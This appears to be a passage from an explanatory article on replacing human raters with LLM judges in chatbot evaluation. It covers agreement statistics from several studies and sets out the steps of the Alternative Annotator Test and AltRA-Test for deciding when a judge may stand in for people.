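New systems also bring new faults. A metric trained on the off-topic replies of 2018 was not trained to detect a chatbot that keeps mentioning its persona at the wrong moment. A person may notice this habit without being told to look for it, and can report it if the form has room for comments. When workers explained their choices to Smith and colleagues, they gave reasons that the win rates alone would not have revealed. Those who preferred the chatbot with dialogue training often wrote about contradictions and whether the conversation flowed, while those who chose longer messages mentioned detail and information.

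### The case for replacing them

LLM judges cost much less than crowd workers, and a researcher who keeps the same model and settings can score a new system months later without recruiting new workers. Crowd ratings can change from one day to the next.

Some judges also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five annotators marked ten kinds of behavior in 1,080 turns from 36 conversations. OpenAI's o4-mini also counted the behaviors in each conversation, and the Spearman correlation between its counts and the human counts was 0.546 for inconsistent behavior and 0.586 for uncollaborative behavior, comparable to the agreement among the annotators. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) tested chatbots in emotionally and ethically difficult conversations, and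 GPT-4o agreed with three annotators most closely on empathy and respectful tone. In MEDAL, however, judges often missed a lack of empathy, so the result for one kind of conversation may not apply to another.

LLM judges do not always agree with people as well as people agree with each other. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two people chose the same answer for 110 of 120 health questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), and none of the LLM judges agreed with them that well. The comparison was harder for the LLM judges because most of them scored each answer separately, while the people saw both answers together.

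Developers can use different evaluators at different stages. *MultiTalk* recommends its judge in place of people during development, when a team may need to compare dozens of versions and can easily reverse a wrong choice. A mistaken claim in a published comparison is harder to correct.

### Evidence that would justify a replacement

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the decision into a statistical test. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining raters:

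1. For each item, record whether the model matches the remaining raters at least as well as the person does, and whether the person matches them at least as well as the model does.
2. Calculate the share of items on which each of the two succeeds.
3. Subtract a small allowance ε from the person's share, because human ratings cost more.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share.
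5. Repeat this for every rater. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

With three raters, the model has to win against two. The allowance ε lets a model pass with slightly worse agreement than the people it replaces, so a researcher should choose ε before seeing the results.

This test requires all raters to judge the same items, which rarely happens in crowd studies. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's rating, and compares agreement in the mixed group with agreement in the all-human group. The model passes if agreement in the mixed group is not meaningfully lower. About 100 items are often enough.

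Both tests show whether a model can replace one rater, but chat studies usually average the scores of several. If one rater has a reliability of one third, that rater's scores correlate at about 0.58 with the opinion that raters share. The average of five such raters correlates with it at about 0.85. A model as good as one rater would therefore be a poor substitute for all five.

Averages can also hide where an LLM judge fails. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of LLM judges for code summaries and commit messages, found that combining human ratings into one label often makes a judge appear to match or beat people on items where raters disagree. In chat, raters may disagree about replies that some people find charming and others intrusive. Evaluations should therefore report results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

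If a judge passes such a test, that would justify using it for the quality, type of conversation and group of raters tested. A judge used to compare systems should also rank them as people do, including at least one system that the judge's developers had not seen when they wrote its prompt. Each new generation of chatbots needs a new sample of human ratings. This might take one or two hundred conversations, which would cost far less than having people rate everything.
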